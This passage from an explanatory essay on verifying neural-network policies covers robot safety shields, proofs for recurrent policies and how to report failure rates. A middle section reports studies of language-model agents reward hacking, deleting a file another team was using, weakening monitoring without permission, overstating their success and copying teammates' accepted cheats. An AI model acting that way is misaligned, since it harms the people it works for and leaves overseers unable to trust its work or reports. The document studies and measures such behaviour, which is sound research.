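The share of feasible histories that fail can help the developer find places where the robot's behaviour depends too much on its route. RNN-ProVe would need a version for continuous sensor readings before it could estimate this share. A robustness check starting from a recorded hidden state can cover sensor noise over the next few steps.

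Another option is a shield, a safety rule that blocks dangerous actions while the robot is running. A shield can work without any analysis of the hidden state because it checks each action regardless of what the robot remembers. But it must allow for what the robot cannot see. If the robot sees 3 metres ahead and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it can stop for a stationary obstacle only if its speed is at most √(2 × 1 × 3) ≈ 2.4 metres per second. Marzari and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly demonstrated shields on small problems with discrete states.

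### A language-model agent tested for cheating

A language-model agent carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, so its history includes its commands and their results. Cheating, or reward hacking, means passing a task's checks without doing what the user wanted.

Gray Swan's cheating test, published in December 2026, covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

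An average over scenarios doesn't show how the failures are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean a low rate everywhere, or cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% can't come from a few scenarios, because a model must cheat in at least 16 of the 25 to average that much. The rates are also uncertain enough that small differences between the best models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

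These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers designed, not from everyday use. A scenario can only measure cheating if it offers a way to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer none. If 2% of a company's tasks were as tempting as the scenarios, and the agent never cheated on the rest, an agent with a rate of 62.8% would cheat on about 1.3% of all tasks (0.628 × 2%). The company's tasks could also offer ways to cheat that no scenario includes.

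In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public dataset, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. In sessions at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The same definitions of failure gave very different frequencies for different users, tasks and models. The study cannot be used to rank the models, because each model handled different sessions.

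How often an agent fails also depends on what happened earlier in the interaction. Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A test of single agents in fresh sessions would miss this effect.

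Training can also make a test less representative. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps, but developers can still train on similar tasks. A company choosing an agent could use the published rates to make a shortlist, then measure failures on its own tasks.

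### How far the survey's advice goes

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend methods according to the developer's goal:

- Use bounds on the output to certify decisions over a neighbourhood of inputs.
- Use exact solvers to find counterexamples for debugging.
- Use linear bounds or probabilistic methods for networks with many inputs or for large numbers of checks.
- Use enumeration methods to find and measure unsafe regions.
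- Use multi-step methods or runtime safety rules when a guarantee must hold over whole runs.

This advice fits the collision avoider well. Bounds can cover the sensor error at one decision, and a multi-step analysis can cover the whole encounter. But the list does not distinguish proofs about whole runs from estimates of failure frequency, and a developer whose sensor has random error needs both.

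The third recommendation needs a restriction for the system under attack. A probabilistic method may show that at most 0.1% of a box leads to a violation, but an attacker needs only one point in that 0.1%. Marzari and colleagues also describe output bounds as particularly suitable for noise and estimation errors rather than attacks. That is a reason to prefer them for noise, but the proof still holds for every input in the box, including any an attacker chooses.

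The robot needs the fifth recommendation, which has the least evidence. The survey's comparisons cover only single decisions by networks without memory, and multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks. Most of the list is of little practical use for the language-model agent. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that violate the piecewise-linear assumptions of many verifiers, and outside testers can only run a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra because they do not have its weights.

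### Does worst-case verification suit policies with a memory?

Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification requires too much computation for recurrent policies and is "misaligned with the structure of history-dependent decision making". They object that a yes-or-no verdict does not measure how many histories fail, and that counterexamples may involve hidden states that can never arise.

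The survey they wrote with Bartocci, however, calls formal verification essential for safety-critical uses because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. The proofs by Hosseini and colleagues show that worst-case verification of agents with memory is possible, at least for small systems with a known model.

The #P-hardness result concerns computing the exact share of hidden states that fail. Checking whether any fail can be much easier, so computational difficulty is a weaker argument against verification than it appears. The objection that some hidden states can't occur applies only to counterexamples. If a verifier proves that no hidden state causes a violation in a set containing all the feasible ones, the proof covers every state the policy can reach. The proof holds however often each history occurs, so it is useful even when the frequencies are unknown.

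The objection about uninformative verdicts is stronger, because recurrent policies often have some feasible violations, as the exact calculation for the 4 × 4 grid showed. Once a developer knows that violations exist, confirming this again adds little, and it is more useful to measure how often they occur. Worst-case verification is therefore most useful for policies with a realistic chance of passing, for instance because a runtime rule blocks the dangerous action.

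### After retraining or a change of environment

A failure frequency depends on both the policy and its environment, so a change to either can make an earlier measurement wrong. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. New instructions can also change the frequency, without any retraining. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more.

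| Result | After retraining | After a change of environment |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness certificate | Run the verifier again | Still true, but the input, ε or rule may no longer fit |
| Counterexample | Test it on the new network | Still a violation, but perhaps more or less likely to occur |
| Closed-loop proof | Prove it again | Valid if the model already allowed the new conditions |
| Share of feasible histories | Measure it again | Measure it again |
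| Failure frequency | Measure it again | Measure it again |

A robustness certificate remains valid when the environment changes because, as Marzari and colleagues explain, the verifier evaluates a single decision independently of the environment. Suppose a verifier has proved that a cart brakes whenever it is within 5 metres of a wall. The proof still holds on a wet floor, but the cart may now need 8 metres to stop. Likewise, a certificate for ε = 0.2 remains correct after someone installs a sensor with errors of up to 0.3, but it doesn't cover all of the sensor's errors.

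After retraining, the developer can reuse the list of inputs, limits and rules, but the proofs themselves apply only to the old weights. For a small change to the policy, old test runs can still provide a bound on the new failure frequency. If both policies are deterministic, they produce the same history until they first choose different actions. The new policy can therefore fail where the old one succeeded only if they disagree at some point. If d is the probability that this happens in an episode of the old policy, then

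new failure frequency ≤ old failure frequency + d.

The developer can estimate d by feeding recorded episodes through the new network and recomputing its hidden states. If the old policy fails in 0.1% of episodes and the old and new policies disagree in 30 of 10,000 recorded episodes, the new policy fails in at most about 0.4%, plus an allowance for sampling error. If they disagree in most episodes, the bound is useless and the developer has to run the new policy.

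### What a report must state

A certificate applies to a set of inputs or histories, while a frequency applies to a distribution of them. A report of a frequency should therefore describe the starting conditions, the environment, the initial hidden state and, for a language model, the instructions.

Readers need to know whether a percentage refers to decisions, episodes or something else. According to Kouremetis, one earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Some figures have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user-reported incidents, but nobody knows how many runs produced them.

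A report on robustness verification should give the perturbation radius ε in the sensor's units and specify whether it limits each reading separately or the total change over an episode. A report on a frequency test should instead give the type and level of any noise.

A statistical result should be reported with its confidence level and the number of independent episodes, although a deterministic proof needs no confidence level. The report should also state whether the developer fixed the test plan in advance and how many policies they tested.

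**The definition of failure** includes how testers detect it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead builds tasks with known loopholes whose use a program can detect. A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest runs. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.02 × 99.2% ≈ 2.7%, more than three times the true rate.
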